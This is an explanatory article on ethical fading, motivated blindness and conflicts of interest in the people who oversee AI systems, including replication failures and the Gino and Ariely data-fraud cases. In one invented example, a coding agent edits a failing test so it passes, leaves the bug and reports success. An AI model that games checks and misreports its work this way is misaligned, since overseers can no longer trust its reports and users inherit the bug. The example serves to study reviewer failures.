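# Ethical fading and motivated blindness in people who oversee AI

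## What are bounded ethicality, ethical fading and motivated blindness?

Behavioral ethics is the empirical study of how people behave when they face a moral choice. Bazerman and Gino (2012) write in *Behavioral Ethics* that earlier research and teaching on ethics concentrated on how people should resolve a dilemma. Behavioral ethicists' most distinctive claim is that decent people often act against their own standards without noticing. This general condition is called bounded ethicality, and ethical fading is one process that produces it. Motivated blindness is the failure to notice someone else's wrongdoing when noticing would be against the observer's interests.

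The claim is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers and their customers rely on people to rate chatbots' answers, approve agents' actions and decide whether models are fit to release. But the psychologists who developed these concepts studied accountants, negotiators, managers and students, not people who judge AI systems, so applying the concepts to AI overseers is inference unless someone has tested this directly.

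### Bounded ethicality

The term "bounded ethicality" comes from Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji's *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (2005). They adapted it from "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's phrase for the limits that circumstances and finite mental capacity put on human reasoning. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed that the resulting errors follow predictable patterns. Chugh and colleagues argued that ethical lapses also follow a pattern, in that they tend to protect a flattering view of oneself.

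A person shows bounded ethicality when they systematically act against their own values without knowing it. The term doesn't cover someone who knowingly lies or someone who sees nothing wrong with lying. In an excerpt from their book *Blind Spots*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel add that the decision harms others in a way that goes against the decision-maker's conscious beliefs.

The flattering view has three parts. People see themselves as moral, so they expect to resist temptation. They also see themselves as competent, so they think they are fit for the role, and as deserving, so they think they have earned whatever they gain. Someone who really had all these qualities would be safe from conflicts of interest, so a person who merely believes they do sees no conflict to guard against. Much of the evidence that Chugh and colleagues cite concerns this overconfidence. In one series of five studies,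 about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. In another study, Babcock and Loewenstein taught participants about self-serving bias. The participants then expected other people to be less objective, but still believed that they themselves were objective.

Such illusions last longest where no evidence contradicts them. People overrate their general concern for the environment but are more realistic about whether they recycle, because their recycling record can prove them wrong. A reviewer of AI outputs who rarely learns which approvals turned out badly is probably prone to similar illusions, though this is an extrapolation from studies of other subjects.

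### Ethical fading

In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) named a process that would produce this condition. In ethical fading, a person loses sight of the moral side of a decision because something else, such as a target or a deadline, takes up their attention. They never weigh right against wrong, because they have taken the situation to be some other kind of decision. Psychologists call that classification a frame. A manager who frames a question as a business decision applies business criteria to it, and may apply them with great care.

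The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a compact car of the 1970s whose fuel tank tended to leak and catch fire in rear-end collisions. Ford's engineers found the danger in crash tests before production began. The company's leaders compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of lawsuits and lives, and went ahead because the lawsuits were cheaper. In *Ethical Breakdowns*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) suspect that few if any of the executives thought they were making an unethical choice, since the cost-benefit analysis had turned it into a business decision. This is a conjecture, as they did not examine the executives. Their article also reports that, according to a Ford official, anyone who took the safety problem to the executive Lee Iacocca would have lost their job. That fits the conjecture badly, because employees who keep quiet for fear of dismissal have noticed the problem.

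The same difficulty runs through the laboratory evidence. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, went through conditions that earlier experimenters had linked to dishonest bargaining, among them high stakes, competition, uncertainty and anonymity. In one such experiment, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more than negotiators who could win $1. Other scholars had read that result as calculation: the lie paid better, so more people told it. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize may instead have narrowed the negotiators' attention to themselves until the ethical question disappeared. Both stories predict the same lies. The three write that researchers had still to confirm the role of fading in these results, fifteen years after the term appeared. (How well the wider body of experiments has held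 up on repetition is a further problem.)

The term "ethical fading" is also used more loosely now. In *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, Codreanu (2026) treats fading as a gradual, cumulative process in which moral considerations drop out of an organization's routines. Tenbrunsel and Messick treat gradual change as only one cause of fading, and in their account one person can lose sight of the ethics of a single decision.

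### Motivated blindness

Motivated blindness is about other people's conduct, whereas the two earlier concepts are mainly about a person's own. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel illustrate it with the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to poor mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. The agencies earned fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and a lenient agency had the best chance of winning new clients. Another of their examples may be closer to AI oversight. A manager who hired someone is less likely to notice that person's infractions than colleagues who have no need to justify the hire, especially when the infractions improve the new employee's results. The same is probably true of a manager who persuaded a team to adopt an AI agent.

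The observer need not be corrupt. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) to explain why professionals often do not realize how much conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Fading and motivated blindness can occur together, but they have different causes. Fading requires something that crowds out the ethical question, such as a deadline, and can happen even if the person gains nothing from the outcome. Motivated blindness requires a stake in the outcome and can happen without any time pressure. In real cases the two can be hard to distinguish. Rees and colleagues give the example of fading in a trader who knew that the returns of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund were statistically impossible, and who said of the obvious question, "You'd stop yourself from wondering." That sounds more like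 avoiding the issue on purpose than failing to notice it. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, describes the similar conduct of Madoff's colleague David Kugel as wilful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something that one could easily find out.

### Four things that make self-deception easier

Tenbrunsel and Messick attribute ethical fading to self-deception. In their model, a cue in the surroundings prompts self-deception, which makes a person less likely to adopt an ethical frame, and the frame shapes what the person does. They leave open whether the self-deceiver knows the truth at some level. They name four "enablers" of the process.

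Euphemism comes first, as when accountants describe practices they might call illegal as "aggressive", or companies say they are "right-sizing" when they dismiss people. The neutral word draws attention to the economics and away from the people who get hurt. One of Moore's business students wrote in an essay that theft was wrong and that he would never steal, then wrote that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying, which he called "a new Starbucks purchasing policy". When Moore pointed out the contradiction, the student stood by what he had written, and Moore detected no insincerity.

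The second enabler is gradual change, the "slippery slope", which has two mechanisms. One is numbing, in which repetition weakens the reproach that an act first provoked. Observers seem to go numb too. In an experiment reported in *Repeatedly seeing headlines of wrongdoing reduces perception of moral offense* (Somers, 2023), researchers texted people headlines about corporate misconduct, and the recipients came to see repeated items as less unethical. The other mechanism is induction. If yesterday's practice was acceptable and today's differs only slightly, today's seems acceptable too, and a long enough series of such steps ends in fraud. An auditor who approved last year's slightly generous accounts, for example, judges this year's against them.

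People also make errors about what caused a harm. They blame individuals and overlook the system that shaped those individuals' choices, they assign blame in ways that suit themselves, and they judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. For example, a seller who keeps quiet about a defect can feel that the buyer ought to have asked. This third enabler may matter a good deal for oversight, because overseers typically fail by omission, when they do not stop a harm that somebody or something else caused.

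The last enabler is that nobody can step outside their own position. Even a person who tries to imagine how a decision affects someone else does so from their own perspective, and Tenbrunsel and Messick consider the belief that one has reached an objective view a form of self-deception. Chugh and colleagues describe a 1954 study that shows the effect in people who were only watching. Football fans from Princeton and Dartmouth saw the same film of a game between their colleges, and each group rated the other side as less fair.

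### Prediction, action and recollection

If ethical fading happens at the moment of decision, people may be unaware of it before and after. Tenbrunsel, Diekmann, Wade-Benzoni and Bazerman built a model on this idea in 2010, and Rees and colleagues later applied it to negotiation. The model divides a decision into three phases and a person's concerns into two sets, called the "should" self and the "want" self. In the prediction phase, the "should" self dominates, and people think about their principles and predict that they will follow them. In the action phase, the "want" self takes over, and people consider what makes sense right now. In the recollection phase, the "should" self returns, and people remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. The errors in prediction and recollection hide what happens in the action phase, so a person can repeat the cycle many times without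 learning from it.

What people predict they will do can differ greatly from what they actually do. In a 2001 study by Woodzicka and LaFrance, which the University of Notre Dame recounts in *We're not as ethical as we think we are*, participants imagined a job interview in which a man asked a young woman whether she had a boyfriend and whether people found her desirable. 68% predicted that they would refuse to answer, and 28% expected to walk out or confront him rudely. When other participants faced the questions in a real interview, nobody refused. Some 52% ignored the harassment and answered, and 26% politely asked why he wanted to know.

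This is good evidence that people are bad at predicting how they will respond to someone else's misconduct. It is weaker evidence of fading, since a candidate who wants a job may see the harassment clearly and decide to say nothing. But poor predictions are a problem for AI oversight even if fading doesn't cause them. A company that asks its reviewers whether they would reject deceptive work, or its executives whether they would delay a launch over a safety finding, gets predictions from the "should" self. Interviews after the event have a similar weakness. No one in these studies was overseeing an AI system, but there is little reason to think that overseers predict their own behavior better than job candidates do. A record of what they did with real cases is better evidence than what they say they would do or did.

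### Actors and observers

Most of this research concerns actors, the people who do the wrong thing, whereas overseers are observers, whose job is to catch it. Observers often recognize wrongdoing better than actors do. Chugh and colleagues doubt that people can recognize their own conflicts of interest, but not that they can recognize conflicts in the abstract or in other people's situations. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which some participants divided a resource between themselves and another person, and others watched someone divide it unfairly. Those who had made an unfair division found it less objectionable than those who had watched one. On this evidence, a disinterested overseer should be a fairly strict judge.

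Findings about actors can be applied to overseers on two separate grounds. The first is that overseers also act. When they approve something, they make a decision in which they can keep or break their own standards, and a deadline can crowd out those standards as it can anyone's. The second is a smaller body of research on observers. In the op-ed *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel extend fading to "condoning" conduct that one would condemn if one were aware of it. Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave participants the role of watchdog and reported a slippery-slope effect, in which observers accept misconduct more readily when it grows in small steps than when the same misconduct happens all at once.

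Even the observer studies involve human wrongdoers. A reviewer may feel no loyalty to a machine and so judge it more harshly than they would judge a colleague. Or the reviewer may not think of a machine's conduct as wrongdoing, and may classify a misleading report from an AI system as a malfunction. In that case, the reviewer never sees the matter as an ethical one. Research on human wrongdoers does not establish which reaction is more common.

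### Who oversees AI, and an example

"Overseer" covers several jobs, which differ in how close the person stands to the AI system's behavior.

| Overseer | What they see | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater | Single outputs, or pairs of them, with written guidelines | Which output is better, or whether one breaks a rule |
| Approver of an agent's actions | A proposed or finished action, often with the agent's own summary | Whether to allow it, reject it or send it back |
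| Safety evaluator | Test results and transcripts | Whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency |
| Release committee | Evaluators' reports, alongside commercial plans and dates | Whether to release, delay or add safeguards |
| Outside auditor | Whatever documents, staff and systems the developer opens to them | Whether the developer's claims hold up |

Raters and approvers are reviewers in the narrow sense because they examine individual outputs, actions or logs. Evaluators are also reviewers in this sense when they read transcripts. A release committee mostly reads what other people have written about the model.

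In an invented case, a software team asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, to fix a bug. One of the team's tests, a small program that checks whether the software does what it should, keeps failing. The agent changes the test so that it passes, leaves the bug in place, and reports success. A reviewer with more work waiting sees the changed files, a list of passing tests and a short summary, and must accept or reject the work.

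Tests can contain mistakes, so changing one is sometimes right, and the reviewer can easily find an innocent explanation for the change. The moral problem is that the report is false, and if the reviewer vouches for it, people who depend on the software will suffer the consequences.

Suppose the reviewer accepts the change. Perhaps the queue had led the reviewer to ask only whether the tests passed, and never whether the report was honest. That would be ethical fading. Perhaps the reviewer had recommended the agent to the team and did not care to look hard at the edited test, which would be motivated blindness. Or the reviewer was tired and missed a line, or showed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output whether or not anything moral is at stake. The log would show the same accepted change in each case, so a researcher has to compare reviewers to tell the causes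 apart. If those who recommended the agent miss the edited test more often than those who did not, their stake in the agent is probably affecting their reviews. If reviewers catch the edit more often after a reminder that users will rely on the report, fading may have been the cause, although the reminder might also just show them where to look.

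## Which of these findings can still be relied on?

Researchers have tried and failed to replicate several of the best-known experiments in behavioral ethics, and other experiments rest on fabricated or altered data. These problems most weaken the claim that a small, well-timed reminder makes people more honest. The claim that a stake in the outcome biases professional judgment has held up better. None of the experiments below involved people who oversee AI, so any lesson for them is an inference.

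### The signing-first experiments

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people lie less on a form when they sign an honesty statement at the top before filling it in, rather than at the bottom afterwards. They argued that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. If the result had been sound, this trivial change in paperwork could have reversed ethical fading.

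The first of the paper's three experiments, described in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023), had 101 participants. They had five minutes to solve 20 math puzzles and would earn a dollar for each one they reported solving. They counted their own correct answers and threw the worksheet away, so cheating looked safe, but each sheet carried an identifier that let the experimenters check it later. Participants then entered their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. Among those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, against 37% of those who signed at the top. Those who signed at the bottom also claimed more for travel, an average of $9.62 against $5.27.

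A second laboratory experiment, with 60 participants, gave a similar result. The third experiment was a field study of 13,488 policies at a car insurance company, whose customers reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 miles more, which looked like honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage to an insurer.

Bazerman and two colleagues who had not worked on the 2012 paper tested whether signing first would also reduce cheating online, and found no effect in five studies. They then invited the rest of the original team to help repeat the first laboratory experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports all six studies, which had 5,794 participants in total. In the direct replication, which had 1,235 participants and an analysis plan registered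 in advance, signing first made no detectable difference to how many people cheated, how much they cheated or what they claimed in expenses.

The two results differ greatly. Cohen's d measures an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how widely individuals vary. In 2012, signing first reduced the scores people reported by 1.05 standard deviations. In the replication, the reduction was 0.04. Too little cheating can't explain the failure, because 56% of the replication's comparison group cheated. Varying the task, the payment, the population or the way people signed didn't produce the effect either. By then, governments around the world had spent time and effort putting the idea into practice.

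Kristal and colleagues also found that, in the insurance data, cars in the sign-at-the-bottom group had averaged about 75,000 miles on the odometer before the experiment began, compared with about 60,000 in the other group. Random assignment should almost never produce such a gap in a sample of that size, so the team suggested that the randomization had failed or had never happened.

In August 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. One of the paper's original authors was "completely convinced" by their analysis and, together with Shu and Gino, had already asked the journal to retract the paper, according to a statement quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The journal retracted it that September.

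Two years later Simonsohn and colleagues reported on their blog that the first laboratory experiment had been tampered with as well. The replication team had posted its data online in a spreadsheet sorted by experimental group and then by participant number. Eight rows in the two signing groups were duplicates or out of order. All eight were among the most extreme in their groups, and all favored the hypothesis. Excel files also keep a hidden record of the order in which the program calculates formulas, and this order survives when someone moves a row. Participant 7 appeared in the sign-at-the-bottom group, but the hidden record placed that row between participants 3 and 10 of the group that signed nothing. One of the six out-of-order rows had moved only within its own group, but the other five were consistent with someone deliberately moving participants between groups. Simonsohn and colleagues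 concluded that two people had independently faked data for two experiments in the same paper.

### Gino, Ariely and what remains in dispute

Harvard Business School, where Gino was a professor, investigated four of her papers, including this one. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reports that the investigators concluded that someone had altered data and that Gino was responsible for fraud. The school put her on leave in 2023. Carapezza reported in May 2025 that the university had ended her tenure, a penalty it had never imposed on a professor before (*In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure*, 2025).

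Gino denies all of it, and her 2023 lawsuit against Harvard and the bloggers states that she "has never falsified or fabricated data", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations*. She has also offered an explanation for one of the four studies, a 2020 experiment on how people feel about professional networking. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, compares the file on the survey platform with the file that Gino posted. The ratings of how "dirty" or "impure" networking felt differ for 104 participants, and only the posted file shows the effect that the paper reported. Gino suggested that somebody with access to her account might have changed the platform's copy. The participants' written comments are evidence against this. One participant wrote that the event felt "dirty", and that person's impurity ratings are the highest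 possible in the platform's copy but the lowest possible in the posted copy. If Gino is right, whoever changed the platform's copy replaced ratings that contradicted the participants' comments with ratings that matched them.

*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) gives a timeline of the signing-first experiment, based on a report by a forensic analyst whom Harvard hired. A research assistant emailed Gino the finished data, with 98 participants, on a Friday in July 2010. Gino saved the file on Saturday evening, and by Sunday afternoon she had sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many changed values. When the assistant happened to send the data again nine days later, it contained none of the changes. Harvard also accuses Gino of fabricating a file in 2023 to clear herself. In a sworn statement, she calls the accusations "false and unfounded" and says she found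 the file among materials from her old office.

No court has ruled on whether Gino committed misconduct. In early November 2026 a federal judge decided all eight of her remaining claims in Harvard's favor. He found that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had revoked her tenure "dishonestly or without a reasonable basis" (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). But he stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked him to reconsider her breach of contract claim, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is still open (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

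The list of suspect papers may be incomplete. A week after the ruling, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2026, *Data Falsificada #5*) presented what they consider evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, a 2011 leadership study in which teams folded T-shirts. Adam Grant, a co-author of the study, had sent them Gino's data file and an earlier one from a research assistant. The shirt counts differ for 29 of the 159 participants who appear in both files.

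The fabricated insurance data reached Ariely's four co-authors from his computer. Simonsohn and colleagues rule out the co-authors as the source but say they do not know for certain who made the data up. Ariely and Gino both deny wrongdoing, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas.

In September 2026 a journal retracted a second paper of Ariely's, a 2002 study that had found people do better work when someone else sets them evenly spaced deadlines. In the data file, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, found that 18 of the 20 proofreaders in one group had a "twin" with exactly the same score on each of three tasks. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledges "serious anomalies" and writes that he cannot answer the questions about them from his records or memory. He later said in a video that the data "cannot be trusted"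 and that he was not sure how it had happened (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). The deadline study is not about ethics, but its problems are a reason to put little weight on results of his that nobody else has reproduced.

### What the co-authors could have checked

After the accusations against Gino, her 148 co-authors had to work out which of their joint papers were sound. Some of them organized a common reporting effort, which became the Many Co-Authors project. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) announced the effort to the other co-authors in *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*. For every study in a joint paper, each author states whether Gino took part in collecting the data, whether the co-authors have or ever had the raw data, and whether the data needed to reproduce the results are available.

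The Many Co-Authors entry for the signing-first paper, *Living #100*, shows how little the authors had seen of each other's work. Bazerman and Mazar said that Gino was involved in collecting data for both laboratory experiments, and Ariely said he did not know. All three said they had never had the raw data for either experiment. Only Ariely reported having raw data for the insurance experiment. Shu's answers are not public.

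These answers are the authors' own statements. A "yes" under Gino's name doesn't prove tampering, and the existence of raw data doesn't prove that they are genuine. Readers can still use the answers to see which results someone other than Gino gathered, and where an outsider could check the published numbers against a source. A release committee that reads evaluators' summaries but never opens a transcript is in much the same position as these co-authors.

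Bazerman's part in the affair is awkward for the field because he helped develop the idea of motivated blindness. In *Inside an Academic Scandal*, Bazerman (2025) describes what he did and did not do to stop the fraud. He had mentored Gino, attended her wedding and written several papers with her on unethical behavior. According to Ethics Unwrapped, he kept believing in the signing-first effect after other researchers had difficulty reproducing it. The episode looks like motivated blindness, because he had a stake in the paper and the friendship and missed warning signs in a co-author's data.

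Bazerman's lapse may have had a more ordinary cause than motivated blindness. He told GBH that he trusted colleagues to vet their own contributions, and that if he was guilty of a failure of oversight here, he was "probably guilty of that on a hundred other papers as well". He called this standard practice among senior researchers in social science. If he never checked co-authors' data, even when he had no special reason to look away, habit and the division of labor explain the lapse about as well as a conflict of interest does. He also helped run and publish the studies that undermined his own result, which someone determined not to know would be unlikely to do. The case illustrates how motivated blindness might seem to the person experiencing it, but one man's recollections cannot show that it occurred.

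### Later replications

Apart from the cases of fraud, three well-known findings have failed to replicate. All three concern how people judge conduct or what makes them behave better.

The first concerns outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck settled the result. In 2010 Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that observers rated the same decision as less ethical when it ended badly, and that the effect was strongest when they could identify the victim. Applied to AI, this would mean that reviewers excuse an agent's reckless action if nothing went wrong. Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the second study in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result. The research network FORRT lists no other replication in its entry for the paper, *Nameless+harmless=blameless*. The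 failure weakens the claim about identified victims in particular. Outcome bias in general is an older idea with its own evidence, much of it from outside ethics, and one failed replication of a special case does not overturn it.

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) used "moral hypocrisy" to mean judging an unfair act more leniently when one has committed it oneself, or when a member of one's own group has. Robertson and colleagues published a preregistered replication and extension in 2024, which FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* records as a failure. The experiment on unfair divisions made a very similar comparison, finding that people who had made such a division minded it less than people who had watched one. Its finding is therefore now weaker support for the hope that a disinterested overseer will be a strict judge.

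The third failed finding is similar to the one about signing first. In a 2008 study, Ariely and others claimed that people cheat less on a test if they have just tried to recall the Ten Commandments. BuzzFeed News reports that other laboratories repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. The journal that published the study attached an expression of concern to it in 2024, citing doubts about whether the results replicate.

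Some work on honesty has fared better, though the effects are modest. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a set of seven preregistered studies with large samples. People who committed in writing to behave honestly were somewhat less dishonest, but there was no credible evidence for another popular idea, that feeling committed to a partner makes people cheat more. The paper also cautions that effects in this field are probably smaller than the literature of recent decades suggests.

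A smaller experiment, *Collective Honesty*, compared signing at the top of a form with not signing at all. Of the 20 people who signed, 2 overstated their results, against 9 of the 23 who did not. The experimenters describe this as a replication of the 2012 paper, but that paper's famous claim was that signing at the top works better than signing at the bottom, which this experiment did not test. Kristal and colleagues expressly left open whether signing is better than not signing, and in their own dice-rolling study people who signed first reported no lower totals than people who did not. A company that asks its AI reviewers to pledge honesty might therefore gain a little, but it should not expect any benefit from moving the signature line.

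### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is evidence only about the effect and conditions it tested, and that evidence is stronger when the study could have detected a small effect. The 2012 laboratory experiments had about 30 people in each group. With groups that small, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance, so published results tend to overstate the effect. The 2020 replication was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Kristal and colleagues combined the data from their six studies and estimated an 88% probability that the true effect on the share of people cheating was smaller than that. There could still be a tiny effect, but not one as large as governments expected.

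A finding can fail to replicate without fraud, because honest researchers get false positives by chance and a repeat can differ from the original in participants or setting in some way that matters. Fraud removes the evidence for a claim but doesn't prove the claim false, so the question is as open as it was before the study. Signing first is in such poor standing because fraud made the supporting data worthless and better data point to no effect.

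Ethical fading could be common even if signatures and reminders of the Ten Commandments do nothing to reverse it. Such reminders may be too weak, or may wear off before people make the decision. But these experiments were among the most direct tests of whether making ethics salient changes behavior. Without them, the case for fading depends more on anecdotes like the Ford Pinto and on experiments whose results have other explanations.

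Many of the unretracted papers that Gino co-authored may be sound. But where she handled the data and no independent team has repeated the work, a cautious reader should treat the result as a hypothesis. An independent test of the 2009 study of watchdogs and gradual misconduct did not support its finding. Bazerman and Gino's 2012 review is less of a worry when used only to define the field, since a definition does not depend on anyone's data.

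In the table, "untested" means that no experiment has separated the proposed cause from its rivals.

| Finding | Original evidence | Repeats and related tests | Present standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People think they are more objective than their peers | Series of five studies | Babcock and Loewenstein's study of self-serving bias points the same way | Well supported |
| A stake in the outcome bends professional judgment | Experiments with auditors | A field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, points the same way, though it changed several things at once | Well supported in auditing |
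| A written promise of honesty is better than none | Seven preregistered studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* | Positive in the small *Collective Honesty* experiment; no difference in one study by Kristal and colleagues | Mixed, with a small effect at best |
| Ethical fading causes misconduct | Case histories, and experiments that calculation could also explain | Rees and colleagues wrote in 2019 that its role still needed confirmation | Untested |
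| Observers accept misconduct that grows in small steps | Gino and Bazerman (2009) | A later replication failed | Failed |
| Observers judge a decision by its outcome, especially if they can identify the victim | Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) | Li and colleagues did not confirm it | Failed for this version of outcome bias |
| People excuse in themselves and their group what they condemn in others | Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) | Preregistered replication in 2024, which FORRT records as failed | Failed |
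| Recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating | Laboratory study by Ariely and others (2008) | Outside laboratories found no effect | Failed |
| Signing at the top of a form reduces lying | Two laboratory experiments and one field experiment (2012), since retracted | Six studies with 5,794 participants found no effect | Failed, with fabricated data in the original |

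## Does a stake in the answer bend a reviewer's judgment?

A stake in the answer does bend judgment, even when the stake isn't financial. In several experiments, people who worked for one side of a dispute or deal interpreted the same evidence in that side's favor. Some did so even in private, when an accurate answer would have earned them money. The effect is large in some laboratory games and modest among working professionals. The participants were auditors, forensic psychologists, students and debaters, so applying the results to people who judge AI systems is an inference.

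### Auditors and the people who hired them

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases to judge. In each case, the accounting rules did not clearly settle whether a company had treated an item correctly. One sports retailer, for example, had sold lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income in the year it received them. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in it.

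Auditors working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If which side they worked for made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100 (p = .037). Over five cases, the gap amounts to less than half an extra approval per auditor, or a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation.

The auditors also made their own estimates of the correct figures. Estimates from those working for the company again favored it, but the paper reports the difference as not significant (p = .081). The test statistic printed beside it would give a p-value of about .046, so one of the two numbers must be wrong, and the result is weak evidence either way.

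The researchers suspected that people accept someone else's slanted judgment more readily than they make one themselves, so they had half of each group work out their own figures before seeing the company's. The order made no significant difference. This is mildly discouraging for AI review, where approvers usually see the agent's proposal first and might hope that forming their own opinion before looking at it would keep them neutral.

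Several things should have made a bias hard to find. The auditors had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. They rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, whereas auditors in practice approve the vast majority. They also had no real client to please. On the other hand, nine auditors asked the researchers to exclude their answers, and a p-value of .037 is not strong evidence by itself.

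### Do biased judges believe their own verdicts?

An auditor who favors a client may know that the accounts are doubtful and approve them anyway. Heavier penalties might stop that auditor, but they would do less to change the mind of one who sincerely thinks the accounts are fine. Moore and his co-authors couldn't tell the two apart from the approval rates, so they ran two more experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers from Pittsburgh.

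The volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller, and an adviser to each. All four read the same report on E-Settle, a company that settled disputes online. The buyer and the seller each announced what they thought the company was worth, and their advisers endorsed the figure or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each adviser also wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see, after being told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that.

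This private, paid judgment tests whether people believe their own biased estimates. An adviser who inflates the price in public to please a seller has no reason to inflate it in private, where the client can't see the number and a wrong answer costs the adviser money. Advisers who know how far they slanted the public figure can correct for it in private, so any bias that remains is bias they haven't noticed or don't know how to correct.

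Much of the bias remained. The table shows how far the average private valuations were from the experts' figure, and the last column gives the advisers' own estimates of how much their role had swayed them.

| Advisers | Average private valuation | Distance from the experts' $14 million | Bias they admitted to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers', Experiment 2 | $9.8 million | $4.2 million below | $0.13 million below |
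| Sellers', Experiment 2 | $17.6 million | $3.6 million above | $0.89 million above |
| Buyers', Experiment 3 | $11.3 million | $2.7 million below | $0.61 million below |
| Sellers', Experiment 3 | $16.5 million | $2.5 million above | $1.14 million above |

In Experiment 2, the advisers rated how much their role had biased them on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 4.6. They knew they were biased and in which direction, but greatly underestimated the size of the bias.

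Advisers also judged their own accuracy poorly. They could try to double the $3 prize by accepting a narrower target, within $1.5 million of the experts. In Experiment 3, 57% took that bet, but only 25% of the valuations were close enough to win it. They chose whether to bet statistically no better than if they had guessed.

Moore and colleagues concede another explanation. The advisers had already taken a position in public and may have kept their private figures consistent with it. If they came to believe those figures, the role still distorted their judgment, but in a different way. If they wrote down figures they did not believe, which $3 may not have been enough to prevent, the experiments are weaker evidence of distorted judgment than they seem. Advisers' private figures did tend to follow what their own clients had announced, but in Experiment 2 the side they advised still made a difference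 after the researchers controlled for this statistically.

### Being on a side was enough

Experiment 2 was designed to show that advisers are more biased when they have more money at stake. Some advisers received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a share that grew as the price moved in their client's favor, and a third group received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The form of pay affected what advisers said in public. Only 17% of those who hoped for a reward from the client endorsed the client's figure outright, compared with about half of the others. When they suggested a change, they usually proposed a more extreme figure. But the form of pay did not significantly change advisers' private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing by helping their clients, leaned toward them.

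Experiment 3 tested friendship instead of money. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The level of contact made no significant difference to the private valuations either. Advisers who never met their clients favored them by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .11).

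These null results are weaker than the main finding. Each experiment had 56 advisers spread over two sides and three conditions, so there were only about nine people in each combination, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The experiments show that having a side can produce a bias on its own, but they leave open whether money and friendship add to it.

Even so, the flat-fee advisers are a problem for the idea of motivated blindness, because they had nothing to lose by judging the company's value accurately. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias", partly because the bias outlasts the role and any motive that came with it. On this view, someone who has argued for one side recalls that side's arguments more easily, and so later judges the whole question from an unbalanced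 set.

Spamann's own experiment used a class exercise in which 391 law students argued an insider trading case before a mock Supreme Court. They then predicted in an anonymous survey who would win the real case. More than half of the students who had drawn the government's side predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Most of the students had received their role less than an hour earlier. In two of the semesters, half of the students first read a reminder to answer as neutral observers, which had no detectable effect.

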